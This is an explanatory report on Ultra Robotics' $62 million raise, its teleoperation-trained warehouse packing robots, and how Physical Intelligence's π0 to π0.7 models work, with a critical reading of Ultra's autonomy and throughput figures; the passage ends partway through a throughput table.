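# Ultra Robotics' $62 million raise and its warehouse packing robots

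## Warehouse packing and Ultra's first robots, 2024 to 2025

On 9 October 2026, Ultra Robotics, a Brooklyn company that rents out robots for packing online orders in warehouses, announced that it had raised $62 million. The total included a $50 million Series A and an earlier $12 million seed round (Roberts, 2026, *Ultra raises $62 million for fast-growing ‘robots as a service’ business*).

A seed round is an early investment in a startup, usually made when the company has a team and a plan but few customers. A Series A is the larger round that tends to follow, once the company has some working business to show investors. Ultra went from founding to a Series A in roughly two and a half years. Its four founders started in 2024 and soon settled on the narrow aim of building a robot that could work at a packing station, the workbench where someone puts ordered items into a bag, envelope or box,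 then seals and labels it.

### One order, from shelf to parcel

Suppose someone orders a phone case and a T-shirt from a small online shop. The shop may well not own a warehouse and instead pay a third-party logistics company, or 3PL, to store, pack and ship its goods.

The shop's stock reaches the 3PL in bulk, often from overseas. A single container can hold many kinds of item, which workers then have to sort into bins of one kind each. *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of an electronics supplier that ships the parts for one laptop series together. The goods then stay on shelves until the order comes in, when a worker (in some warehouses a robot) fetches the phone case and the T-shirt and puts them in a bin that the warehouse's software ties to that order. Gathering different items into one set like this is called kitting. The bin then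 moves to a packing station, where a person takes out the two items, folds the shirt if needed, puts both in a plastic mailing bag, seals it and sticks on the address label. All of this has to happen before the carrier's truck comes in the afternoon.

Jon Miller Schwartz, Ultra's chief executive, described most of this route in The Next Next's *Revolutionizing Warehouse Automation with Jon Miller Schwartz of Ultra*, a podcast interview with the host Jason Jacobs. It is the fullest account of the company's first year, though as a founder's account it tends to favor the company. The episode is undated, but Schwartz's timeline places it in about March 2025. He said that the company had incorporated about a year earlier and had settled on its direction in June "of last year", some nine months before the interview. That June was in 2024, since Ultra was in the summer 2024 group of Y Combinator,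 a startup investor. The show, now a podcast about ice hockey, began in 2025, according to Play Podcasts' *Puck Academy*.

3PLs range from giants such as DHL and FedEx to regional firms that serve one part of the United States or specialise in one type of product. Schwartz told The Next Next that many of them, including some large ones, pack everything by hand. Amazon's warehouses, where mobile robots carry whole shelves around, are not typical of the industry. Prologis, which owns and rents out warehouses, estimates that only a fraction of warehouses have advanced automation.

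Packing stayed manual longer than moving shelves did because conventional automation starts by removing everything that varies from a task. Schwartz's example was a water bottle, which must arrive at exactly the same spot every time so that the robot can go there and close its gripper. A car factory can arrange this because the same door panel comes down the line thousands of times. At a packing station, by contrast, the next order may be one small rigid box or three floppy garments. A plastic bag sags and clings to itself, and its opening is never in quite the same place twice. The procedure also changes from one warehouse to the next, and often between clients within a warehouse, because a 3PL packs for many brands and each can have its own preferences about what goes into the parcel and how.

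Packing is dull work for people but hard to automate. The notes to The New Warehouse Podcast's *AI-Powered Warehouse Robots Redefining Order Packing*, another interview with Schwartz, describe it as both repetitive and complex. The goal is always to put the items in, seal the package and label it, but the movements differ a little every time. A conventional robot needs the movements to repeat as well. Engineers can sometimes make that happen with special feeders and fixtures, but they have to come back whenever the products change. A company with Amazon's volume can afford this, but a mid-sized 3PL usually can't, or would be paying for a machine that sits idle once a client leaves.

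### The founders and Voodoo Manufacturing

Three of Ultra's founders had faced this problem as factory owners. Schwartz, Max Friefeld and Oliver Ortlieb all studied at Harvey Mudd College in California and have started three companies together. The first, Layer By Layer, made software for 3D printers and ran a marketplace for printable designs. They sold it to MakerBot, then the best-known maker of desktop 3D printers, and moved to New York as a result. NextView Ventures, which is not a neutral source because it has invested in the team twice, says the partnership goes back thirteen years.

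Their second company, Voodoo Manufacturing, was a 3D-printing factory. It aimed to link a large number of printers with software and robots to make plastic parts in the United States at prices that could compete with injection moulding overseas. Injection moulding is cheap per part but requires an expensive mould upfront. 3D printing needs no mould, so a customer could change a design from one batch to the next. The founders built robotic systems to do some of the factory's repetitive manual work. According to Schwartz's account in The Next Next, these systems worked until something moved, and they stopped working when seasonal temperature changes slightly warped the whole building.

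Schwartz did not explain the mechanics, but such a system usually fails because something has moved. An engineer programs the arm to go to one point, close the gripper, lift, go to another point and open the gripper. The arm repeats those positions very precisely, which is normally a strength, but if a printer has shifted by a few millimetres relative to the arm, the gripper closes in the wrong place. Engineers can add a camera and software to correct for the shift, and good industrial systems often have both. But each correction handles only a kind of change that somebody foresaw, and it adds to the maintenance.

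Before Ultra, Friefeld worked at Boston Consulting Group on the operations of large logistics networks, for clients including the US Postal Service and Amazon's robotics arm. Schwartz joined Arena AI, where the fourth founder, Chetan Parthiban, was one of the first machine-learning scientists. Parthiban had studied mathematics and robotics at the University of Pennsylvania, and at Arena he worked on software that makes rapid, repeated decisions. He became Ultra's chief scientist. These biographies come from Y Combinator's profile *Ultra*, which also includes the founders' launch post.

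### Training a robot by example

The founders thought a small company could now automate packing because of imitation learning, in which engineers train a neural network to reproduce movements from recordings of human demonstrations. The trained network replaces the list of positions.

The recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. As the person guides the arm through the task, a computer records the picture from each camera and the position of every joint many times a second. Training then adjusts the very large number of weights in a neural network π. The goal is for π(*o*), the network's output for the camera pictures *o* at one instant, to be as close as possible to *a*, the joint positions the person chose at that instant, on average over the whole recording. Roboticists call the trained network a policy. It runs without the person: the cameras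 supply a new *o*, the network computes π(*o*), the arm moves to that position, and the cycle repeats.

The network works from the picture rather than from a fixed location for the phone case. If the case lies two centimetres further to the left, the picture changes and so does the output, provided the demonstrations varied enough for the network to learn the connection. Such a system should have little trouble with a building that warps by a few millimetres.

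Schwartz explained the method to The Next Next by comparing it to chatbots. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far, and a robot policy can use the same type of network to predict the arm's next position from camera images. The comparison is fair as far as the architecture goes. Some newer systems, called vision-language-action models, also take a written instruction. Schwartz said the method can also control machines with too many joints for anyone to write out their movements, such as humanoid hands, though this second advantage matters less for packing.

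A well-known weakness of imitation learning, though, is that the network is trained only on situations that came up during the demonstrations. A small error can put the arm in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors can build up until the arm is in a position that no demonstrator ever reached. Programmed robots fail when their surroundings change, but imitation-trained robots can also fail this way when nothing around them has changed, and it is hard to predict when.

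### The 2024 demonstration

Ultra's launch post included a short video of such a policy in use. Startup Intros (2024), a directory of young companies, dates the post to 20 August 2024, about two months after the founders settled on their direction.

The founders remotely controlled a pair of research arms to pick items, grasping them and moving them elsewhere, and collected about two hours of data. They trained a network on this data to take in two colour video feeds and output positions for the arm's joints and gripper ten times a second. According to the post on Y Combinator's site, the robot then picked items fully autonomously.

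Two hours is very little data. If the team recorded at the network's later output rate of ten times per second, the recording held about 72,000 moments, but neighbouring moments are nearly identical. At ten seconds per grasp, which is only a rough guess, it held around 720 separate grasps. It was a real achievement for a team of four to go from there to a robot that picks things up by itself, on hardware the team had not designed. A few years earlier, a task like this would have needed a good deal of hand-written code to find objects and plan grasps, and the code would have needed changes for each new kind of object.

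The post also had clips of what the founders called emergent behaviour, meaning actions the robot had learned from the data without anyone programming them. Everything an imitation-trained robot does fits that description, so the term is less informative than it seems.

The demonstration provided little evidence of reliability. The founders published no success rate or number of attempts, and a video of a robot succeeding is compatible with almost any failure rate. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a robot makes *n* attempts under the same conditions and never fails, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A team therefore needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to show that its robot fails less than once in a hundred grasps. Even one failure in a hundred is not especially good for a warehouse. At a station that completes 500 orders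 a day, with one grasp per order, it would mean five stoppages daily, each of which a person would have to fix.

The robot in the video was picking, which is only the first part of packing. The later steps are opening a limp bag, getting a garment inside without catching the edge, sealing the bag and labelling it, and these are where soft materials cause the most trouble. The video supported the claim that imitation learning could work with little data and cheap arms, but whether a robot could run a packing station still had to be tested in warehouses.

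### From Y Combinator to the first customers

The founders did not set out to build robots. They had run a hardware business and knew how hard it was, and Schwartz told The Next Next that they spent their first three months looking at software-only ideas and talking to as many people in the industry as they could. The obvious idea was to sell tools to other robotics companies, but in early 2024 there were too few of them, most were very young, and they wanted to build everything themselves, down to the motors in the joints. By June 2024 the founders had concluded that to do anything in robotics, they would have to make the robots.

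Schwartz acknowledged the danger in this. He said that people who love robots tend to start with the technology and then look for problems to solve with it, and that many robotics companies have failed. Logistics seemed to have a real need for robots. Online shopping had grown quickly during the pandemic, warehouses were already used to the idea of robots, and Friefeld knew the business. Packing also appealed because the worker stands in one place, so the robot would not need to walk or drive.

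That summer the company went through Y Combinator's three-month programme in San Francisco, as both of the founders' earlier companies had. The founders spent almost all of that time on the AI, the newest and least proven part, to find out whether a trained network could do a task reliably enough to be worth selling. Schwartz said they convinced themselves it could. They raised the seed round in September 2024 and returned to New York to build something a customer could use.

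Ultra's founders bought off-the-shelf hardware for the robot. Many robotics companies design their own actuators (the motors that drive each joint) and assemble their own arms, which gives them control over cost and performance but takes years. The founders bet that existing arms were already good enough, and that most of the remaining work was in the software and in getting robots to run properly at customers' sites. That bet explains much of how quickly the company moved afterward. But competitors can buy the same hardware, so Ultra needs some other advantage.

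The first robots went into warehouses in the autumn and winter. NextView Ventures says it took six months to go from start to deployment, which fits if the count begins in June. By about March 2025, Schwartz said, "multiple" robots were packing orders every day in customers' buildings, and the company's Y Combinator profile describes them as generating revenue. Neither Schwartz nor his investors said how many robots there were or named a customer, so it is hard to judge how large this first business was.

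One early customer shipped certain products in bulk, with workers at the back of the warehouse who did nothing but pack the same item repeatedly. Ultra's robots took over part of that work, and the workers moved to organising stock on the shelves and packing more complicated orders. This was a sensible first job for a robot, but it was also the easiest version of the task because it lacked most of the variety that had kept packing manual. At that stage, the robots still packed more slowly than people. Schwartz compared the dexterity of the best robots anywhere to that of a child between six and twelve months old, who can grab an object and turn it a little.

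### The labour-shortage claim

Ultra's early sales pitch was mainly about labour. Ultra argued that a 3PL has to ship parcels every day but can't count on enough people turning up, whereas a robot packs a predictable number of orders seven days a week. At small and mid-sized firms, Ultra made this pitch directly to the owner or the head of operations.

In their launch post, the founders wrote that the United States had in 2018 entered "its first labor shortage in over 60 years", and by 2024 was short of more than 1.3 million workers. They cited no source and did not define a shortage. The usual measure compares job openings with the number of unemployed people. It gives some basis for the 2018 date, because that was when openings first outnumbered the unemployed in the monthly survey of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But that survey goes back only to December 2000, so it can't support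 a comparison over 60 years, and the founders must have taken that part from somewhere else. The figure of 1.3 million is harder to assess without a definition. Even if it is right, it covers every kind of job in the country, so it is of little use for judging the shortage at packing stations.

The founders told a story about warehouse work in which a partner hired twenty temporary workers for a day, fifteen came in the morning, and five returned after lunch. In NextView Ventures' version, the figure is five out of twenty-eight. These may be different days or different companies, or the story may have changed in the retelling. Both versions describe people who took the job and then left. Employers can have this turnover problem even in a country with plenty of workers, if the work is unpleasant enough for what it pays.

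When The Next Next asked Schwartz whether people didn't want these jobs or there were too few people to fill them, he said it was probably a mix, and that it also depended on what companies could afford to pay. This claim is more modest than the one in the launch post, and more believable. A 3PL with thin margins struggles to fill a tiring job at the wage it offers and would like an alternative, which is enough to explain why customers were interested.

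Schwartz said that no customer had replaced a worker with an Ultra robot, since all of them were growing and used the robots to keep up. He expected that packing would probably lose some jobs in the long run. If packing jobs are hard to fill mostly because people won't do the work at the going rate, a cheaper robot is an alternative to raising wages, and customers may start replacing workers soon after their growth slows.

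### Deployed robots as a source of data

The founders had a second reason to get robots into warehouses quickly. Language models improved greatly as companies trained them on more text, and Schwartz expected robots to improve in the same way with more recordings of robots at work. But the internet has far fewer such recordings than it has text, so Ultra planned to make its own in paying customers' warehouses. Schwartz described a flywheel in which each robot would handle different items under slightly different procedures, the data would improve the models, and better models would help Ultra sell more robots.

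It was also part of his answer on competition. Because anyone can buy the hardware, he said, the advantage would have to come from the data and the relationship with the customer, who is more likely to take a second robot from a company whose first one already works. Ultra would only pack orders at first. After a few years it would move on to other stations where a person stands in one spot and shifts items from one place to another.

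The plan is plausible, but in 2025 Ultra had mostly yet to carry it out. A handful of robots produces little data by the standards of language models. A robot that packs the same bulk product all day, as at that early customer, also records thousands of nearly identical successes, and a network learns little from each additional one. Recordings of unfamiliar items and failures are more useful, especially when a person steps in and shows the robot what it should have done. Ultra wanted both revenue and training data from its first warehouses, and these goals were somewhat in tension, because the easy jobs that its early robots could do well enough to earn money taught them less than harder jobs would have.

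## How the AI models that control the robots work

Ultra's 2024 demonstration ran on a neural network that the founders had trained on two hours of recordings. By early 2026, its robots in customers' warehouses used models from Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose neural networks to control robots. In its section of a Physical Intelligence post that February, Ultra wrote that it had moved from π0 to π0.5 and then to π0.6, and that each model brought a significant improvement (Physical Intelligence, 2026).

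All three are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take a written instruction as well as camera images. The network in the demonstration learned only from its own recordings, whereas a VLA starts from a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web what T-shirts and plastic bags look like. The VLA then trains on recordings from many different robots before it starts on a particular job.

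### From camera images to arm movements

*π0* (Black, Brown et al., 2024) sets out the design that the later versions build on. Suppose a two-armed robot like those in the paper's experiments stands at a packing station with the instruction "put the T-shirt in the bag". It has one camera facing the table and one on each wrist. Fourteen numbers describe its posture by giving the positions of six joints and a gripper on each arm.

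The network cuts each picture into small patches, then converts the patches and the pieces of the written instruction into long lists of numbers in the same format. A large transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, relates these lists to one another. It can then link the word "T-shirt" to the patches that show crumpled white cloth. For this part, Physical Intelligence started with PaliGemma, an open vision-language network with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that had learned to connect images with text but had never controlled a robot arm.

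The company added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, which it calls the action expert, to produce movements. The action expert uses the processed images and instruction, along with the joint positions, to output a chunk of 50 consecutive positions for every joint and gripper. Most of the robots in the paper follow 50 commands a second, five times the rate in Ultra's demonstration, so one chunk covers a second of movement. The robot carries out the first 25 commands, then takes new images and computes a new chunk.

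Between those moments, the robot moves without checking its cameras. If the shirt slips out of the gripper just after a chunk begins, the arm keeps moving for up to half a second as if it still held the shirt. Computing time is less of a limit. Black and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds to compute a whole chunk on a consumer graphics card. Processing the pictures, the instruction and the joint positions took 46 milliseconds, and generating the movement took 27.

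### Flow matching, with a small example

Training a robot to match its demonstrators as closely as possible on average goes wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators grip the left edge of a bag's opening and half grip the right edge, the single answer with the smallest average squared error is the point midway between them, where there is nothing to grip.

π0 avoids this with flow matching, a technique that also has uses in image generation. The network learns to turn random numbers into a movement in several small steps. For each training example, the computer takes a recorded chunk of movement *A* and an equally long list of random numbers ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It also picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two lists:

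*X* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

When τ is 0, *X* is pure noise, and when τ is 1, it is the recorded movement. The network receives *X*, τ and the observation *o* (the pictures, the instruction and the joint positions), and outputs a direction *v* in which to change *X*. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L*(θ) = E ‖*v*(*X*, τ, *o*; θ) − (*A* − ε)‖²

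Here *A* − ε is the straight line from the noise to the recorded movement. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences over every number in the chunk, and E means the average over all recordings and all random draws of ε and τ. (The paper prints the line the other way round, as ε − *A*, but its own rule for generating movements only works with *A* − ε.)

For the robot above, a chunk holds 50 × 14 = 700 numbers. In this example, one of those numbers is 0.8 for the left edge of the bag and −0.8 for the right. In this recording the demonstrator went left, so *A* = 0.8. The computer draws ε = −0.4 and τ = 0.25, which gives *X* = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and training shifts the weights a little to reduce it.

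When the robot is working, it has no recording to use as a target. It sets *X* to random noise, then takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the network's current output to *X*. If *X* starts at −0.4 and the network outputs 1.2 at every step, each step adds 0.12 and *X* ends at 0.8.

When the training data includes both edges, the network's output changes as *X* changes. The network still learns an average, but only over the recordings that could have led to the present *X*. Suppose *X* is 0.3 halfway through, at τ = 0.5. That could be a mix of 0.8 with noise of −0.2, or of −0.8 with noise of 1.4. Under a normal distribution, −0.2 is about 2.6 times as likely as 1.4, so the average direction leans slightly toward the left edge. A step or two later, the right edge has become much less likely and the average direction points far more strongly to the left. The arm ends up at one edge of the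 bag, though different random numbers could have sent it to the other.

Black and colleagues also chose τ so that training concentrated on the noisier mixtures. They reasoned that camera images narrow down the right movement much more than a caption narrows down a picture, so the early steps, which depend most on the images, are the hard part to learn.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Training has two stages, which use the same formula on different data. Pre-training comes first and uses a broad range of data. For π0, this was over 10,000 hours of robot recordings, mostly Physical Intelligence's own, which covered 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples of one job. The simplest jobs needed about five hours of examples, and the hardest needed 100 or more.

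Pre-training on broad data and fine-tuning on skilled demonstrations make up for each other's weaknesses. Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so a network trained only on their best work has few examples of how to recover when small errors build up. The broad data includes many fumbles and second tries, so a network trained only on it can recover but works clumsily. The fine-tuned model is meant to move like the skilled demonstrators most of the time and use what it learned from the broad data to recover from mistakes.

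Evidence from 2024 supported this, though Black and colleagues ran only ten trials per task. The tasks included building a cardboard box and packing eggs into a carton. With both stages of training, π0 earned more than half of the available points on every one, and it usually did better than the same network with either stage left out. But the robot got points for each egg it placed, so the scores overstate how often it would have finished a carton.

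Ultra's warehouse data goes into both pre-training and fine-tuning. The charts in the February post label all the models that Ultra tested as "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the job. One chart compares two versions of π0.6, one trained on Ultra's data only during fine-tuning and the other during pre-training as well. The second had higher throughput.

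Neither company said how many hours of recordings were used or which ones, so outsiders can't tell how much data the gain required. The arrangement is also relevant to Schwartz's argument that data would protect Ultra from competitors. Ultra can reserve fine-tuning data for its own model, but data used to pre-train a general model could in principle help anyone who uses that model. The companies did not say in the post whether other customers get the version trained on Ultra's recordings.

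### What changed in π0.5 and π0.6

π0 did best in settings close to its training data. In its announcement of the next model, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company argued that the biggest challenge in robotics was generalisation, meaning doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. A warehouse that takes on a new client has exactly this problem.

The solution was mostly more varied data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) wanted a wheeled robot with arms to tidy homes it had never been in, but they had only about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in homes. They mixed these with recordings from fixed robots and laboratories, questions and answers about web images, and step-by-step instructions that people had given to robots. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing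 housework. With the resulting model, a robot could clean a kitchen or bedroom in an unfamiliar home, a job of 10 to 15 minutes.

π0.5 is also trained differently. During pre-training, it represents movements as discrete symbols, much as a language model represents words, because this makes it simpler to train on text and movements together. The action expert and flow matching are added only in the second stage, when the model must produce fine movements quickly.

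π0.6 kept this general design and enlarged it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, list more pre-training data from several kinds of robot, a newer vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (Google's Gemma 3) and an action expert of 860 million parameters, nearly three times the size of π0's. OpenTau, an open-source project that has rebuilt the model, gives two further differences from π0.5. The camera images have twice the resolution in each direction, at 448 by 448 pixels, and generating a movement takes five flow-matching steps where it used to take ten. In the example above, each step would then add 0.24. The published material does not separate the effects of these changes. It is at least easy to see why four times as many pixels would help a robot find the edge of a clear plastic bag.

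### Subtasks and customers' procedures

π0.5 also introduced a step that matters a good deal for a 3PL. Before it moves, the model writes itself a short instruction. Given the overall task "put away the dishes", it looks at the scene and outputs text such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then works from that text. Black and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities:

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *g*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *g*)

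where *g* is the overall task, *s* the written subtask, *o* the observation and *a* the chunk of movement. The vertical bar means "given". The overall task *g* is missing from the first factor on the right, so once the subtask is fixed, the movement depends only on the subtask and on what the robot observes.

As a result, the robot can use the same movement in many procedures. A warehouse's clients might differ in whether they want garments folded, a thank-you card added, a packing slip added, and a bag or a box. Those four choices make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 procedures. Training a robot on whole orders might require demonstrations of all 16, but about eight subtasks are enough to build them: fold the garment, add the card, add the slip, put the items in the bag, put them in the box, seal the bag, close the box and stick on the label. If a new client wants a new combination of familiar steps,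 the robot then needs a different list of instructions and perhaps no new demonstrations.

In its part of the February post, Ultra similarly wrote that π0.6 follows instructions more closely than earlier models, and that breaking tasks into subtasks lets its robots work by themselves across "more permutations of customer workflows". Ultra did not say whether the model writes the subtasks or its own software supplies them. Software seems the more natural choice where a client's procedure is fixed in advance, since a model that writes its own subtasks can choose the wrong one. In the 2024 tests of π0, step-by-step commands from a human expert improved the robot's work more than commands from a second AI model did.

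The method depends on the robot following its text instructions, even when they conflict with most of its training data. If nearly every recording at a station shows a shirt being folded, a model can learn to fold any shirt it sees and ignore the instructions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *π0.7*. Their data contained many recordings of robots clearing tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked for the reverse. The π0.5 and π0.6 models had trouble, while the newer π0.7 model did much better. Ultra's fine-tuned version of π0.6 may behave differently at a packing station, but if it has trouble, it would probably be with a client's unusual request.

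### Learning from attempts and corrections: π∗0.6

A robot that perfectly imitates a teleoperator is only as fast as the teleoperator, and people work more slowly through a remote robot arm than with their own hands. On 17 November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced a variant called π∗0.6 that also learns from the robot's own attempts through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task, gets a score for the outcome, and adjusts to score better.

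The robot starts with a model fine-tuned on demonstrations and attempts the job many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over by teleoperation when the robot is about to make a serious mistake. Recordings of all the attempts, including the failures, go into the next round of training.

The difficulty is to work out which moments in a ten-minute attempt were good ones. Amin and colleagues train a separate network, the value function, to look at the camera images and estimate how many time steps remain until the job is finished. Attempts that end in failure carry a large penalty, so the estimate also gets worse when the robot is heading for one. Write *V* for minus the estimated number of remaining steps. The advantage of what the robot did over the next *N* steps is then

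advantage = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*

Suppose the value function estimates 400 steps to go as the gripper reaches for a bag, and 320 after 50 more steps. The advantage is −320 + 400 − 50 = 30, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50. If the bag slips instead and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is −420 + 400 − 50 = −70.

For each recorded moment, the computer checks whether the advantage is above a threshold for that task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the text that the model receives. The model still learns by imitating both good and bad moments, but the labels now distinguish them. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that had this label in training. The computer labels all human corrections positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

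The researchers thought corrections alone would not have been enough. Corrections help with large mistakes, but taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and even an expert can't use them to improve subtle things such as the robot's overall speed. Most of the gain in speed has to come from the robot learning from its own better and worse attempts.

The team tested the method on tasks involving laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, which the team scored on button-up shirts, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the button-up shirts. In a separate test on T-shirts and shorts, the team used no human corrections, only two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts on four robots,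 and throughput still rose by half.

The box task is the closest to Ultra's work, and the team set it up as in a real factory. The robot had to fold a flat sheet into a box, label it and place it in a crate. Each of two training rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with interventions. Throughput fell after the first round but was about double its starting level after the second, when the success rates for folding and labelling were each about 90 per cent. But the robot had 600 seconds per box, and most of its failures came from running out of time. Training also took up to 320 hours of robot time, if all 1,920 attempts kept to that limit, and people had to judge the outcome and reset the scene after each one.

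Ultra's robots also require interventions every day, and the company says the resulting data improves the next version of its model. Ultra is probably using the interventions as additional demonstrations rather than training the way π∗0.6 was trained, because its published results are for π0.6 with supervised fine-tuning and it doesn't mention a later model. Additional demonstrations would teach the robots to recover from mistakes but wouldn't make them much faster.

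### π0.7 and the shirt-folding experiment

Physical Intelligence published π0.7 in April 2026. It has the same basic parts as π0.6, and the company says the training recipe matters more than the architecture, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The main change is in the prompt. Besides the task and subtask, the text can specify how fast the job should go, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the recording contains a mistake. The prompt can also include subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates these while the robot works.

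The quality labels let the company use recordings that it would otherwise have thrown away. Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model when the data was labelled, but could make it worse when it was not. This matters to a company that collects data from working robots, because its recordings include the robots' mistakes.

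In the experiment with industrial arms, Physical Intelligence tested whether a skill can move from one robot to another. The company had collected most of its folding data on pairs of small, light arms. It had no laundry recordings from its pair of UR5e arms, an industrial model that is longer, much heavier and harder to teleoperate precisely. The team laid a T-shirt flat in front of the UR5e arms and had π0.7 fold it. The robot could earn one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the result, and only a score of six counted as a success.

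For comparison, ten teleoperators tried the same task on the same arms. They were among the most experienced 2 per cent of the company's operators, with an average of 375 hours, but none had folded a shirt on these arms. Each made three attempts without practice.

| | Average share of points | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

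The model used movements that differed from those in its data. People folding with the small arms tend to tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suits the way the UR5e arms stand. In a test closer to packing, the robot had to put two shirts in a paper grocery bag. In the training data, the small two-armed robot held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. A single UR5e arm did this by lifting the shirts in from above.

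The near-tie with the teleoperators is weaker evidence than it looks. An 80 per cent success rate over 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 63 to 90 per cent, and the paper does not give the number of attempts by the robot. There is also a small error somewhere, because 30 attempts cannot produce a rate of 80.6 per cent, since 24 successes would be 80 per cent and 25 would be 83.3. The teleoperators were also using the machinery for the first time and would presumably have improved within a day. The experiment does show that a model can fold shirts fairly well on arms for which it has no folding data. This is commercially useful because a company could record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and then use the skill on sturdier ones.

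π0.7 could also reduce the need for fine-tuning. Without any for the particular task, it roughly matched the specialised π∗0.6 models on laundry, espresso and boxes, partly because its training data included recordings of those models at work. For some new jobs, a person could talk the robot through the steps, and the team then trained a model to issue the same instructions by itself, with no new teleoperation. If this worked in warehouses, setting up a robot for a new client would become much cheaper. Ultra has not reported using π0.7, however, and reliability is still a problem. Ai and colleagues put success at often more than 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, but at 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. At a station with 500 orders a day, even 80 per cent would leave a person with 100 failed orders to sort out.

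## Results in working warehouses and the human help behind them

Ultra published its fullest account of how its robots perform for paying customers on 24 February 2026, in its part of a Physical Intelligence post. Ultra showed an uncut video of a robot packing real orders with π0.6 for a full shift and reported the robot's autonomy as 96.4 per cent. It also reported that its robots succeeded more often with π0.6 than with π0.5, and packed more items per hour when Physical Intelligence had included Ultra's recordings in pre-training.

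Uncut video of a shift is much better evidence than the short clip in the founders' launch post eighteen months earlier, because nobody can edit out the failures. But a robot looks much the same on video whether a neural network or a remote operator is moving it. Viewers can see that the orders got packed, but they have to rely on Ultra's own count for the 96.4 per cent figure.

### What 96.4 per cent autonomy means

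Ultra did not define autonomy. Weave Robotics, the other company in the post, whose laundry-folding robots use the same model, measured it as a share of total time. The simplest assumption is that Ultra did too, in which case the remaining 3.6 per cent would be about 17 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift.

Ultra gave no count of interventions, so those 17 minutes could be 17 rescues of a minute each or about 100 corrections of ten seconds each. In the second case, somebody has to step in roughly every five minutes, which is a very different job for the person on call. Weave did report that adding its data to pre-training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry.

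Ultra may instead have counted orders. At 150 orders an hour, a robot packs 1,200 in an eight-hour shift, and a person would have helped with 3.6 per cent of them, or about 43. If each of those took a minute, the person was in control for 43 minutes, or 9 per cent of the shift. The robot would then have worked without help on 96.4 per cent of orders but for only 91 per cent of the time.

Ultra also did not say how many shifts it had recorded, why it picked this one, how long the shift lasted or what was in the orders. Packing identical small boxes is far easier than packing loose garments for six brands. Even with the same products, the choice of shift could matter a good deal. If a robot's shifts averaged 93 per cent, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of twenty would typically be close to 97. Nothing suggests that Ultra chose its best shift, but companies rarely publish their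 average one. The figure is best taken as what a robot can do on a good day at a familiar site, and is probably higher than the average across Ultra's robots.

### The comparisons between models

Ultra gives no exact numbers in its text for the two comparisons, but the axes of its charts narrow them down. The success-rate axis runs from 85 to 100 per cent, so the results for both π0.5 and π0.6 presumably lie in that range. Starting the axis at 85 makes a gain look larger. If the rate rose from 92 to 96 per cent, for example, the second bar would be more than 50 per cent taller than the first. The magnification is arguably fair here, because the people on call deal only with failures, which would fall by half in that example.

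Ultra did not say whether its success rate was per item or per order, or whether it included orders completed with a person's help. A per-item rate would overstate how often the robot completes larger orders. If mistakes are independent, a robot that handles 95 per cent of items correctly completes a three-item order without a mistake only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

The charts have error bars showing 95 per cent confidence intervals, which is more care than most robotics startups take. The intervals account for random variation within Ultra's tests, but they can't show whether the same gain would appear in another warehouse. Ultra did not give the number of attempts.

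### Items per hour and items per day

The throughput axis runs from 125 to 175 items an hour. The only stated value comes second-hand. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes a rate of 165 items an hour to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. That fits the axis, and it is presumably the result for the better of the two models. (The 92 per cent in the title is for Weave's laundry robot, so it is not a rival figure for Ultra's shift.)

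Ultra's other throughput figures look inconsistent with this one at first.

| Date | Throughput | Origin | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2025 | About 200 packages an hour | Schwartz, to The Next Next | 18 seconds per package |
| February 2026 | 125 to 175 items an hour | Chart axis in the post on Physical Intelligence's site | 21 to 29 seconds per item |
| February 2026 | 165 items an hour | Levine, according to RoboHorizon | 22 seconds per item |
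| October 2026 | Up to 1,000 items a day | Ultra, according to Deutscher | 29 seconds per item over eight hours |

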